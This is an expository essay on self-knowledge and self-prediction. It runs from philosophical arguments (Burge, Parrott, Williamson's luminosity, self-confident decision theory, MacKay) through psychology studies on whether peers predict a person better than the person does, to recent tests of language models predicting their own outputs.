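Burge supports step 3 with the example of a juror who knows that he believes the defendant is guilty. The juror realises that his evidence is weak and that he ought to suspend the belief, but the belief stays. He now has to find a way to get rid of it, as he might with a habit like biting his nails. Burge says this isn't critical reasoning, because in critical reasoning the belief would go as soon as the juror saw that it was unjustified.

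Gertler defends the rival view that self-knowledge rests on ordinary evidence or on a reliable process. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, thought that the brain scans itself. He could agree with Shoemaker that no rational agent is self-blind, because an agent whose scanner didn't work wouldn't count as rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, Christopher Peacocke questioned the order of explanation in Burge's argument. He asked whether critical reasoning gives people the right to rely on their judgements about their own thoughts, or whether they must already have that right to use those judgements in critical reasoning.

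Burge also accepts that much human reasoning is "blind, poorly accessible, and unaware". On his argument, the juror has to know what he believes and what supports it, but not how his brain weighs testimony.

### Parrott's reply

Parrott grants that self-blindness is impossible but denies that anything follows about the nature of belief. Two properties can be independent even though a certain kind of thing must have both. A bicycle has wheels but no engine, and a motorboat has an engine but no wheels, but a car needs both because of what a car is. Similarly, a belief and the awareness of it can be separate states even if a rational agent must be capable of both.

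To explain why a rational agent needs this awareness, Parrott imagines discovering one of his beliefs from his behaviour. He notices that he checks his locks more often than he did anywhere else he has lived, and that he walks home fast, glancing over his shoulder. This is good evidence that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe, but not that it is unsafe. A rational agent takes its beliefs to depend on its reasons for them, but if it learned about all its beliefs this way, it would always have to allow that it might have no reason for them.

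Now suppose the neighbourhood really was dangerous but has slowly become safe. The resident says it is safe when asked, but he keeps fitting extra locks. Parrott thinks he may still believe it is dangerous, though that belief is now irrational. If a belief is separate from the awareness of it, such cases are easy to explain, because tiredness or distraction might keep someone from noticing what he believes. Philosophers who treat awareness as part of belief can also allow for mistakes, but only by adding conditions or special categories of belief.

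Parrott's standard for rationality is fairly undemanding. A rational person may have forgotten her reasons for a belief, or never have reflected on it, as long as she would judge, if the question came up, that there are good reasons for it.

### What a reliable process can do unseen

An agent can act sensibly without a concept of itself. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs notes that a dog goes into the kitchen because it wants food and thinks there is food there. These reasons explain what the dog does, even though it has no concept of itself as the one acting. Roelofs uses the term "rational agency" only for the more reflective kind found in adult humans, but argues that even this doesn't require the concept "I". He gives the example of Alfie and Bettie, a future couple whose minds are so closely connected that they think only as "we". Some philosophers hold that people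 act intentionally only if they know what they are doing. Roelofs notes that this could mean only that the agent must represent its action in a way that connects it with its beliefs and desires, which a dog's brain can do. On a stricter reading, a rational agent must also think of the action as its own.

Yudkowsky applies a similar standard to beliefs in a comment on *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*. He counts seeing that your shoelaces are untied as rational because sight produces beliefs that are evidence about the world. He adds that seeing needs no deliberate control.

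On these views, reliability is the test of a decision process, whether or not the agent can observe it. But a process may be reliable only in certain surroundings. Suppose a traveller always eats at the busiest restaurant without realising it. She eats well until restaurants start paying people to fill their tables. If she knew her own rule, she could see at once what had gone wrong, but she only notices that her meals have got worse. Her earlier choices were good even though she didn't observe the process behind them, but observing it would help her repair it.

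### Choosing how to choose

Requiring an agent to choose its decision procedure rationally before any choice can count as rational leads to a regress. To choose procedure 1, the agent needs procedure 2, which it must have chosen by procedure 3, and so on. If it has to finish each of these choices before it can use the result, it can never begin.

The same thing happens with time. The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the more equally attractive two options are, the harder it can be to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. A shopper might spend an hour choosing between two toasters that she would like about equally. She could first work out how much time the decision deserves, but that takes time too, and so does deciding how long to spend working it out.

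Suppose that comparing the toasters improves her choice by £8 on average and takes £1 worth of time. Planning the comparison adds £2 of benefit and takes another £1 worth of time. Planning how to plan adds only 50p and also takes £1 worth of time, so she should plan the comparison but skip planning how to plan. But working out these figures takes time too, so at some point she has to rely on a rule she hasn't worked out for the occasion, such as "ten minutes is enough for a toaster".

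The regress can stop at a procedure that the agent did not choose. People get their first ways of deciding from evolution and upbringing, and a robot gets them from its builders. An agent can use such a procedure to find the option with the highest expected utility. That meets the best-choice standard, which applies to the choice and not to the history of the procedure. The agent can later examine the procedure, using whatever abilities it then has, and perhaps replace it.

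It might seem safer to stop at a procedure that recommends itself, the test that Pettigrew applies to decision theories. The trouble is that a bad procedure can pass. Suppose an agent believes that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. It has used this rule nine times, and the rule has failed every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, so it puts the chance of success next time at

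(0 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 1/11

This agent instead counts the nine failures as evidence that its rule will succeed next time, and puts the probability of success at (9 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 10/11. Each new failure makes it more confident in the rule. A person would soon see that the rule is useless, but only by judging it with a different rule.

### Luminosity

Even an agent with a good procedure has to apply it to its own beliefs, aims and options. This would be easier if those were luminous, meaning that the agent could always know them. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that no interesting mental state is luminous. Parrott applies a version of his argument to belief, and we can use it for the resident of the improving neighbourhood.

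Suppose his confidence that the neighbourhood is unsafe falls steadily from 90% to 10% over 8,000 hours, or 0.01 percentage points an hour. For simplicity, assume he believes it is unsafe as long as his confidence is at least 50%.

1. At hour 4,000 his confidence is exactly 50%, so he still has the belief. At hour 4,001 it is 49.99%, and he no longer has it.
2. He can't feel so small a change. If he thinks at hour 4,000 that he has the belief, he will almost certainly think so at hour 4,001.
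3. At hour 4,001 he would be wrong.
4. At hour 4,000 he is right, but he could very easily have been wrong.
5. If he could so easily have been wrong, he doesn't *know* that he has the belief.
6. So at hour 4,000 he has the belief and is not in a position to know it. Belief is therefore not luminous.

The argument works at any threshold, not just 50%, but it depends on step 5, which requires knowledge to be safe from error in nearly identical cases. One objection is that being cold and believing that one is cold may be so closely connected that a person who has done everything possible to decide whether she feels cold can't be mistaken. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, by the philosophers Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein, answers that this doesn't cover snap judgements, which make up most everyday choices.

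The argument implies ignorance only near a boundary, and Parrott thinks that rational people can usually know what they believe. But decision theory requires more than this, because it uses exact numbers. As Isaacs and Levinstein point out, nobody can feel the difference between a probability of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. People can also be wrong about their options. In one of Isaacs and Levinstein's examples, John thinks that picking up $100 from the pavement is an option, but when he bends down, his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital without the money.

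### Self-confident decision theory

An agent that is uncertain about its own beliefs can lose money on a bet that looks good. Suppose Jane's probability of rain is 1/2, but she gives a probability of only 1/2 to the claim "My probability of rain is 1/2." Someone offers her a bet on that claim in which she wins $2 if it is false and loses $1 if it is true.

EU(accept) = 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1) = +$0.50

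Jane accepts the bet because doing so maximises her expected utility. But the claim is true, so she loses $1. Nobody with her beliefs could have won this bet. By contrast, losing a similar bet on the weather would only have been bad luck, because she could have won with the same beliefs on a dry day.

Isaacs and Levinstein propose a *self-confident* decision theory, which changes the probabilities in the calculation. Let w be a way the world might be, and let D be the agent's actual situation, meaning its beliefs, utilities and options.

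Standard rule: choose the option A with the highest Σ P(w) × U(A, w)

Self-confident rule: choose the option A with the highest Σ P(w | D) × U(A, w)

The only change is that the agent now ignores possibilities in which its own beliefs, utilities or options differ from the real ones. Given D, Jane's probability of rain is 1/2 with probability 1. Accepting the bet is therefore worth −$1, so she refuses.

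Jane can use D without knowing it, because any decision process that maximises expected utility already takes the agent's actual beliefs, utilities and options as its inputs, whether or not the agent can report them. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine building a robot, Hal, from materials that will always leave him unsure of his own beliefs. His builder can still give him a decision process that makes him act as if he were sure of them.

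Another of their examples makes Jane lose money whatever her probabilities are. Her probability of rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks each is equally likely. She can buy either or both of two bets, which cost 25 cents each and pay $1 if they win:

- the rain bet wins if it rains and her probability of rain is 0.4;
- the dry bet wins if it stays dry and her probability of rain is 0.6.

Suppose her probability of rain is 0.6. By her own estimate, the rain bet wins with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it is worth 30 cents and she buys it. The dry bet wins with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it is worth 20 cents and she refuses it. But the rain bet can win only if her probability is 0.4, so the bet she bought can't win. If her probability is 0.4, the same reasoning leads her to buy only the dry bet, which again can't win.

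| Jane's actual probability of rain | Standard rule | Self-confident rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | buys the rain bet and is certain to lose 25 cents | buys the dry bet, which is worth 40 cents |
| 0.4 | buys the dry bet and is certain to lose 25 cents | buys the rain bet, which is worth 40 cents |

Under the self-confident rule, when her probability of rain is 0.6, she takes for granted that it is. The rain bet is then worth nothing, and the dry bet wins if it stays dry, which has probability 0.4. She makes an average of 15 cents if her probability of rain is accurate. In each case she buys the bet she refused before.

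In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that decisions based on more of the truth never look worse in advance, provided that the agent's act and the facts in question are independent. This suggests that Jane should want to use the self-confident rule. By her own estimate, always accepting the $2 bet is worth 50 cents, while accepting it only when it would win is worth $1, because she gets $2 half the time and nothing the rest of the time. Isaacs and Levinstein add that although Jane's actual probabilities favour using the truth about her situation, an agent that doesn't know its own probabilities need not expect that following them, *whatever they are*, will go better if it also uses that truth.

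### Can anyone follow such a rule?

The obvious complaint is that this rule gives Jane no guidance. Isaacs and Levinstein quote the philosopher Frank Jackson, who says a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind and calls for "a story from the inside". Their rule can be very strange from the inside. To win a nickel, a self-confident agent following it would bet her life that her beliefs, utilities and options are exactly what they are. She would win, but she might well expect to die and have no idea why she had accepted.

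They reply that the standard rule has the same defect. Suppose a woman thinks that rain is likely but has no idea how likely she thinks it is. Someone offers her a bet on rain at even odds. According to the standard rule, she should accept because her probability is above 1/2, but she can't consult that number.

They add that the self-confident rule is sometimes easier to follow. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die. He thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, but he isn't sure whether he would prefer a world without them. Standard causal decision theory tells him to press if he would prefer that world, so he can't tell what it recommends. Under the self-confident version, he can reason by cases.

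1. If he does value killing them more, then, taking those values for granted, he is probably a psychopath and pressing the button would probably kill him.
2. If he values letting them live more, he has no reason to press it.
3. Either way, he shouldn't press it.

These replies show that neither rule can always guide an agent, but they don't show that both rules guide it equally well. People often have a fair idea of how confident they are, so they can follow the standard rule approximately. Someone following it will never stake her life on a bet that she expects to lose. The self-confident rule therefore seems more convincing as a design for Hal than as advice for Jane. Isaacs and Levinstein themselves ask why an agent shouldn't also act as if it were certain of its height. They reply that decision theory already includes beliefs, utilities and options but not height, and that an agent whose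 actions could respond to its height might do well to act that way.

The rule can only use the agent's actual beliefs, so it would not have helped the mirror robot whose prior probability for "that is me" was zero.

### Learning the wrong lesson from one's own behaviour

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) show in *Misinterpreting Yourself* how an agent with a wrong self-model can make matters worse by trying to correct it through watching its own behavior. Their main example is *present bias*, the tendency to give the future less weight when choosing than one would like. Their agent underestimates its own present bias. It uses Bayes' rule correctly but never questions its view of its own motives.

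One of their illustrations is a student who goes to too many parties. Suppose that h hours of parties a week are worth 12h − h²/2 to him at the time and cost him 10h later, in lost study and sleep. If he gives the future a weight of w, he maximises

12h − h²/2 − w × 10h

which gives h = 12 − 10w. He would like w to be 1, and 2 hours of parties. He thinks that w is 0.9, but it is really 0.7.

The 12 stands for how appealing parties are, which he doesn't know exactly. Each week he estimates it by averaging his long-run belief about parties with his impression of that week's parties. Over the weeks, those impressions average 12.

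1. At first he believes that the appeal is 12, so he predicts 12 − 9 = 3 hours.
2. He actually goes for 12 − 7 = 5 hours on average.
3. Later he remembers how long he stayed but not how appealing the party seemed beforehand. He is sure that he gives the future a weight of 0.9, so he concludes that the parties must have been better than he expected.
4. He now expects more of the next parties, so he stays even longer, and has to explain that too.
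5. His long-run belief settles at 16. He predicts 16 − 9 = 7 hours. When the time comes, he averages his belief of 16 with a typical impression of 12 to get 14, and goes for 14 − 7 = 7 hours.

In general, his long-run belief settles at

true appeal + (believed weight − actual weight) × future cost / (1 − l)

where l is the share of his estimate that comes from his long-run belief. Here that is 12 + 0.2 × 10 / 0.5 = 16.

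By the end, his predictions of his own behaviour are exactly right on average, and nothing he remembers contradicts his self-model. Yet he does worse than a student who has the same bias but knows about it. That student would keep believing that the appeal is 12 and would go for 5 hours.

| | Hours | Value if the future counts fully | Value at his actual weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he would like | 2 | 2 | 8 |
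| The student who knows his own bias | 5 | −2.5 | 12.5 |
| The student who misreads himself | 7 | −10.5 | 10.5 |

Seven hours is worse than five by either measure. He goes to more parties than he would want even in his most impulsive moments. Heidhues and colleagues prove that a mistaken self-view causes this kind of harm whenever learning that an activity is more attractive would make the agent do more of it both now and later. The same mechanism could lead a smoker to decide that smoking helps him concentrate, or someone who avoids the gym to overestimate how unpleasant exercise is.

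The student's misreading makes his predictions wrong when circumstances change. Suppose the later cost of an hour rises from 10 to 15. He predicts that he will cut down from 7 hours to 16 − 13.5 = 2.5, but he only cuts down to 14 − 10.5 = 3.5. He concludes from the extra hour that parties are even better than he thought, so his belief about how good they are rises to 18, and he ends up at 4.5 hours. Similarly, a dieter who blames his cravings on one diet may learn that he can't keep to it and still be just as overconfident about the next.

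This student may therefore appear to know himself on a test that asks people to predict their own behaviour. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this has happened with payday-loan borrowers. Hunt Allcott and others estimated that inexperienced borrowers gave the future a weight of 0.73 but believed that it was 0.92. For experienced borrowers, both figures were 0.86. If borrowers learn the truth about themselves, their beliefs should fall towards 0.73. If they misread themselves as the student does, their *measured* weight should rise towards 0.92. The experienced borrowers' 0.86 is closer to 0.92 than to 0.73. They also still overestimated how much they would respond to a payment for borrowing less. But Allcott and his co-authors suggest that borrowers understood their present bias all along and instead learned how hard it is to repay. No study has directly tested whether people who predict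 themselves well are misreading their motives.

The model assumes that people remember what they did. *Remembering past present biases* (Bakó, Ertl and Kiss, 2026) found that present-biased participants recalled fewer of their earlier choices than others did, and that people may remember their past decisions as more virtuous than they were. If the student forgets some of his longest nights, he has less to explain, so his belief about parties may rise less. His predictions would probably stay too low.

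Misjudging oneself can occasionally help. Suppose a worker repeatedly divides tasks between now and later, and puts off too much because present bias makes him underweight how busy he will be later. He underestimates this bias, so he explains the delays by concluding that he must often be very busy. An ordinary day then seems quieter than usual, and he is willing to do more. In one version of Heidhues and colleagues' model, he works exactly as much as someone with no present bias who knows how busy he really is. They present this only as a possibility, and in other versions he takes on too much work early.

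### What reflection can repair

Heidhues and colleagues also apply the model to prejudice. An employer who thinks he is fair, but has an unconscious bias against some applicants, may explain his hiring record by deciding that those applicants are less deserving. He then treats them even worse. If someone makes him aware of the bias, he no longer needs that explanation, and his behaviour may improve even though the bias remains.

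In *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*, Yudkowsky describes this kind of correction by comparing the brain to a flawed lens that can learn about its own flaws and allow for them. He once asked people in a chatroom whether they expected a nuclear war within 20 years. One man didn't expect one for 100 years, and when Yudkowsky asked why so long, he said, "Pure hope." The man would have hoped just as much in a world where war was coming, so his hope was no evidence of peace. He could have worked this out and lowered his confidence in the forecast without seeing how hope acts on his brain.

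The student could correct himself too. Suppose he notes before each party how appealing it looks. After a few months his notes average 12, so he can't explain his extra hours by saying the parties were more appealing than that. If he averaged 5 hours while he still believed the appeal was 12, he can work out his real weight on the future from 5 = 12 − 10w, which gives w = 0.7. He still has to be willing to doubt his self-model, which the student in the model never does.

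Notes would not help the student if he couldn't observe his reasons. Heidhues and colleagues consider an agent who feels an urge but can't directly observe its cause, and who explains it by his existing view of himself. The student would then write down 16 instead of the correct 12, and his notes would confirm his mistake.

Reviewing a decision immediately afterwards can also mislead. In *I would not have done that*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) report that knowing how a decision turned out distorts people's memory of it, even minutes later. People can also be accurate about one part of themselves and wrong about another. A research review described in the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026) concludes that self-knowledge depends on the context and can change, and is not a single general skill.

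An agent that checks itself has to use the faculties it is checking. Checking can still help, but this limits how much. Suppose a woman gets 10% of her judgements wrong. Half of these errors come from carelessness, and she catches 80% of them each time she looks again. The other half come from a bias that affects her checking as much as her original judgement, so she never catches them. One round of checking reduces her error rate from 10% to 6%, and another reduces it to 5.2%, but no number of rounds will bring it below 5%. To do better, she needs a check that her bias doesn't affect, which another person may be able to provide.

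## When can others predict an agent better than it predicts itself?

When a woman's bias affects both her judgements and her checking, a friend may easily spot her mistakes without being wiser than she is. An *outside predictor* is a person or system, other than the agent, that forecasts the agent's choice. Being outside is enough to give it several advantages.

One advantage of an outside predictor is that it can keep its forecast from the agent. If the diner's friend had known that he would defy her by ordering the lamb, she could have said "fish" aloud and secretly written "lamb" on a napkin, and her written forecast would have been correct.

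The friend loses this advantage if she has to show him her real forecast before he orders. However well she knows him, he will order something other than what she writes down. A waiter who knows them both and says nothing can easily predict his order. This holds even if physical laws fix every event in the restaurant, because the friend's note affects what he orders and the waiter's unspoken prediction does not.

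An outsider may also see parts of the agent that the agent can't. The film of the catchers, for example, recorded an angle of gaze that they couldn't describe. An agent also can't finish a full simulation of its own decision before it decides, but an outsider with a copy of its program and a computer sixty times as fast can simulate a one-minute decision in a second.

Finally, an outsider has often watched other agents in the same position. A family planning its first kitchen knows its own plans in far more detail than its builder does, but a builder who has fitted two hundred kitchens knows how often families go over budget.

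An agent can sometimes learn what the outsider knows. The family can ask the builder, for example, and the catchers can watch the film. The agent may also know about plans and feelings that nobody else knows about, and it can often make its forecast come true by acting on it.

### A forecast that is right for everyone else

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay thought that a forecast of a man's behavior could be correct for everyone watching him even though the man himself would not be right to believe it. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), MacKay imagines a "super-scientist" who can see everything in the man's brain and calculate what it will do next. This scientist would seem to know the man's decision before the man made it, which might make the decision an illusion. MacKay asks what would happen if the man read the scientist's description of his brain and believed it.

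1. If the description covers the part of his brain that regulates his metabolism, believing it makes no difference, so he can safely believe it.
2. If it covers the part that controls his breathing, the excitement of reading it may change how fast he breathes. The scientist can allow for this. For example, if reading the paper would raise his rate from 14 breaths a minute to 16, the scientist writes 16.
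3. If it covers the part that will store the description itself, that part is still blank. Whatever the scientist writes will change it. To allow for the change in advance, MacKay argues, the brain would already have to be in the state that the description is going to produce.
4. The man would therefore make the description out of date by believing it, and the scientist knows this.
5. The truth is something that anyone would be right to believe. The description is valid for the scientist, who keeps it private, but it is not "the truth", because the man would be wrong to believe it.

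MacKay concludes that the man's decision is "logically indeterminate" for him, even if his brain obeys physical laws throughout. The argument applies even to a man who is willing to act as predicted.

Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, objects that a forecast can allow for the effect of telling someone about it. Telling someone a forecast is a physical event like any other, and in a deterministic world a good enough scientist could calculate its effects. MacKay accepts this for breathing, so he needs step 3 to show that beliefs are different. But the scientist can describe the man's brain as it will be after he reads the forecast, rather than as it was before. The forecast could say, "Once you have read this, you will believe it and order the lamb." That sentence may well be true once he has read it.

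MacKay's argument is stronger if the description has to be complete, because all of it would then have to fit into the part of the brain that stores it, and the size argument counts against that. A forecast of a single choice is much smaller. Whether the man can safely believe it depends on how he reacts to forecasts. If he would order the lamb whatever anyone predicted, he can read the forecast "lamb", believe it and be right.

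A defender of MacKay could point to the follower, who does whatever he believes he will do, but this defence doesn't cover the man who is set on lamb, because he would be wrong to reject the forecast "lamb". The follower would not be wrong to reject it, even if the scientist correctly expects him to accept it. If he believes "lamb", he will order the lamb, but if he rejects that forecast and believes "fish", he will order the fish and be right about that too. He differs in this from the people watching him, who would be mistaken to reject the forecast.

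Fink recommends the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins's 1971 reply, which adds "other things being equal" to the forecast. Suppose the scientist's private forecast is "He will order the lamb if nobody tells him about this." The man can read that, agree that it was true, and order the fish. Everyone would be right to believe the same statement, so there is no truth that only the onlookers can accept. But the man wanted to know what he will do now that he has read the forecast, and he has learned only what he would have done without it. This seems to explain better than MacKay's account why the forecast is useful to the scientist and not to the man.

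### What only a modeller can see

In *Two Tales of Epistemic Models*, Liu (2019) finds a related gap in the models that logicians and game theorists use to describe knowledge. Such a model lists the possible states of the world and, for each one, the states that the agent would consider possible if it were in that state. Liu calls a state a *doxastic blindspot* ("doxastic" means "about belief") if the agent would not consider it possible in any state. The mirror robot that gave "that is me" a probability of zero is a simple example of an agent with a blindspot.

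| What the machine in the steel really is | What the robot considers possible |
|---|---|
| The robot's reflection | An enemy |
| An enemy | An enemy |

We can draw up this table, but the robot can't, because it would have to consider the first row possible. Liu concludes that such blindspots make sense only from the outside. An agent may suspect, as most people do, that it has a blindspot, but while it has one it can't identify the possibility it is missing.

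An outsider with the same blindspot would be no help. Liu proves this in a strong form by extending a result that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. The members of a group must all make the same decision if four conditions hold:

- any two situations give a member either exactly the same information or information that has no possibility in common;
- the members have the same blindspots;
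- they use the same decision rule, and if it would give the same decision in every situation they might be in, it also gives that decision when they don't know which situation they are in;
- everyone's decision is common information in the group.

The agents' private information can differ by any amount. Suppose two mirror robots of the same make guard the same room, one with a better camera and the other with a better microphone. If they meet these conditions, they will both fire or both hold fire, but their agreement would be poor evidence that the machine they see in the steel is an enemy. A robot from another maker that had encountered mirrors before would be a much more useful partner.

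Liu's other example involves Ann and Bill. Everything Ann knows is true, and whenever she knows something, she knows that she knows it. But sometimes she doesn't know something and doesn't realise it. Bill knows all this about her. They have agreed to say only what they know and to be as helpful as they can. Bill asks Ann whether she knows that the mathematician Michael Atiyah claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

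1. Ann doesn't know about Atiyah's claim, so she can't say yes.
2. She doesn't know that she doesn't know, so she can't say no. She says nothing.
3. Bill reasons that if she had known, she would have known that she knew, and would have said yes. Therefore she doesn't know.
4. If Ann knew as much about herself as Bill does, she could ask herself the same question, find that she had no answer, and reach the same conclusion.
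5. She would then know that she didn't know, so Bill's description of her would no longer be true.

Bill can therefore know a true description of Ann that she can't know while it stays true. Liu concludes that even an agent as capable as Ann may be unable to remove the difference between the two points of view. But Ann's discovery removes a gap in her knowledge, whereas the diner's knowledge of his friend's forecast only made the forecast false. People often remove such gaps. For example, someone who can't remember the capital of Mongolia tries for a few seconds, fails, and says she doesn't know. Bill might lose his advantage over a person like that after asking her one question.

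### What people say about their own reasons

These arguments show that an outsider can have the advantage, but we need experiments to find out how often real outsiders do. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review by Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 people in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, chose the best pair and explained their choice. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the experimenters asked directly whether position had affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

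Nisbett and Wilson suggest that when people explain their own choices, they rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause such choices, which outsiders share. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants judged a job applicant from her file, in which the experimenters varied several facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants' reports of how each fact had influenced them mostly matched the guesses of people who had only read a description of the facts, and not the actual effects. If this result is typical, people explain their own judgements no better than a stranger would.

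Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Critics objected that they never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of the job applicant data found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. Another example in the review relied on unpublished data about how much electric shock people would accept after taking a placebo. Morris and colleagues' studies of how people choose homes and films also count against Nisbett and Wilson's general claim.

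*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment because they looked for the wrong thing in introspection. A shopper who says "this pair felt smoother" may be reporting correctly how it felt. She doesn't know that the pair's position made it feel smoother, but the experimenters learned that by comparing many shoppers, and she could hardly have learned it by examining her own mind during a single choice.

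Her mistake matters more when she has to predict what she will do in new circumstances. Suppose the experimenter reverses the order of the stockings. The shopper expects to choose the same pair again, while the experimenter thinks she is most likely to choose whichever pair is now on the right. Over many shoppers, the experimenter's predictions should be more accurate than the shoppers' own, although they will often be wrong about a particular person.

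### Forecasting votes and exam results

A review in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which people predicted what they would do in an upcoming election. Strangers who were given just five pieces of information about each person's views predicted that person's behaviour almost as well. The correlation between forecast and behaviour was 0.51 for people predicting themselves and 0.48 for the strangers, where 0 means the forecasts contain no information about how people will differ and 1 means they match perfectly. According to the review, other researchers have found much the same for scores on intelligence tests.

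However, a correlation doesn't measure how far the forecasts are from the truth. *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* (Helzer and Dunning, 2012) reports that people's forecasts about themselves correlate with what happens as well as their peers' forecasts about them do, but that the peers are less overoptimistic. The invented exam marks below show how both can be true.

| Student | Actual mark | Peer's forecast | Student's own forecast |
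|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 77 | 85 |
| C | 90 | 91 | 99 |

Each student's forecast is exactly 8 marks above the peer's, so the two sets of forecasts have the same correlation with the actual marks. But the peers' forecasts are off by an average of 2 marks and the students' by an average of 8.

Helzer and Dunning ran three studies to find out where the optimism comes from. In two of them, people predicted their own score on an upcoming exam or a laboratory task, and a peer predicted it too. People gave more weight than their peers did to the score they were aiming for, and less to past results. Suppose a student has averaged 74 and is aiming for 90. If she weights the two numbers equally, she predicts 82. A peer who gives the target only a quarter of the weight predicts 78.

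The students knew the peer's method. When they predicted someone else, they thought past behaviour was the better guide. But they thought their own aspirations would be more useful to someone predicting them.

People make a similar exception for themselves when they predict how circumstances will affect behavior. In *Considering the Situation* (2013), Emily Balcetis and David Dunning asked people how circumstances would affect their own willingness to help others and that of their peers. Participants expected circumstances to affect their peers but thought they themselves would act much the same either way. Their predictions about their peers were closer to how people actually responded.

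Dunning was involved in the voting, exam and helping studies, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. But evidence from people who know each other well supports the same conclusion. The Psychologist reports that peers begin to predict a person's actions better than she does when they know her and the action matters to her. For example, roommates and parents have predicted how long students' romances would last more accurately than the students themselves. They often know less about the relationship than the couple do, but they have less reason to hope it will last.

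### Which traits people judge best in themselves

Whether people or their friends know more also depends on the trait. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 participants rate their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each participant. The participants then took a series of behavioural tests, and Vazire checked the ratings against the results.

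| Traits | Best judge | Vazire's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Related to neuroticism, such as anxiety | The person | Hard for others to observe |
| Related to intellect, such as creativity | Friends | People care too much about the answer to judge themselves well |
| Related to extraversion, such as talkativeness | All about equal | Easy for everyone to observe |

Vazire had predicted this pattern, which makes it more convincing than if she had found it by searching through the data. It also helps explain the exam forecasts, because students care about their marks and a stranger can easily use a record of past marks. A stranger has less of an advantage in predicting how nervous a student will feel the night before, because the student may hide her nerves well and has little to gain by deceiving herself about them.

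### Failing to foresee one's own good decisions

People can also expect too little of themselves. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by the economists Chad Kendall and Anujit Chakraborty. Participants started each round with a dollar and decided how much of it to leave in a risky investment. They then learned how the investment was doing and could withdraw their money.

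To use invented figures, suppose each dollar invested has an even chance of becoming $1.50. Otherwise, the investor can withdraw and get 80 cents, or stay in and get a smaller amount, x. An investor who is sure she will withdraw can ignore x. Each dollar she invests is worth 0.5 × $1.50 + 0.5 × $0.80 = $1.15 on average, so she expects to gain by investing. But x can matter to an investor who doubts that she will withdraw.

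| x | Sure she will withdraw | Thinks it 60% likely | Sure she will stay in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $1.15 | $1.09 | $1.00 |
| Nothing | $1.15 | $0.99 | $0.75 |

An investor in the middle column who cares only about her average return would invest if x were 50 cents but keep her dollar if x were nothing. About 60% of Kendall and Chakraborty's participants did something like this, changing their investment in response to a bad outcome that they would never accept. When it was time to withdraw, they almost always made the right choice. They saw themselves do so over 20 or more rounds but learned very little from it.

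An outsider could have applied Laplace's rule of succession to that record of 20 correct withdrawals in 20 attempts. The rule gives a probability of 21/22, or about 95%, that the next withdrawal would be correct too. At that probability, the investment in the example is worth about $1.13 even if x is zero.

The experiment didn't compare participants' forecasts with anyone else's, so it doesn't directly show that outsiders predict better. Many participants might also have correctly predicted what they would do in the second step if asked. They may have gone wrong by not thinking about that step, or not using what they knew about it, when making the first decision. In the best-fitting model, people act as if their future selves might blunder, and they give future payoffs too little weight because those payoffs seem faint when imagined. Together, these two errors accounted for the behaviour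 of about 90% of participants. Kendall recommends planning the later choice before making the earlier one.

### Tests on language models

A language model is a program that learns from text how to produce more text. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict features of its own short answers, such as their second letter, and trained another on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, against 31.8% for GPT-4o, a more capable model. When the two models predicted GPT-4o's answers instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. But GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would give in to pressure from a user, scoring 76.5% against 74.5%. Models also failed to predict features of their own longer answers, such as stories.

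Later results conflict. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models explained themselves better than more capable models could. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that models had no advantage over nearly identical models.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found an advantage for self-prediction in one pair of models but no consistent pattern. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped to predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

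In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed 12 models the exact test questions and asked them to predict their own behaviour. On average, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with its actual behaviour. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted that model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35.

An agent can predict itself better than others can without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may predict itself well because it uses the same learned concepts to predict its behavior as to produce it, without being aware of its own processing.

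### What decides between the two

A forecaster's errors have two parts. The *bias* is how far the forecasts are from the truth on average, and the *spread* is how much the individual errors vary around that average. Over many forecasts,

average squared error = bias² + spread²

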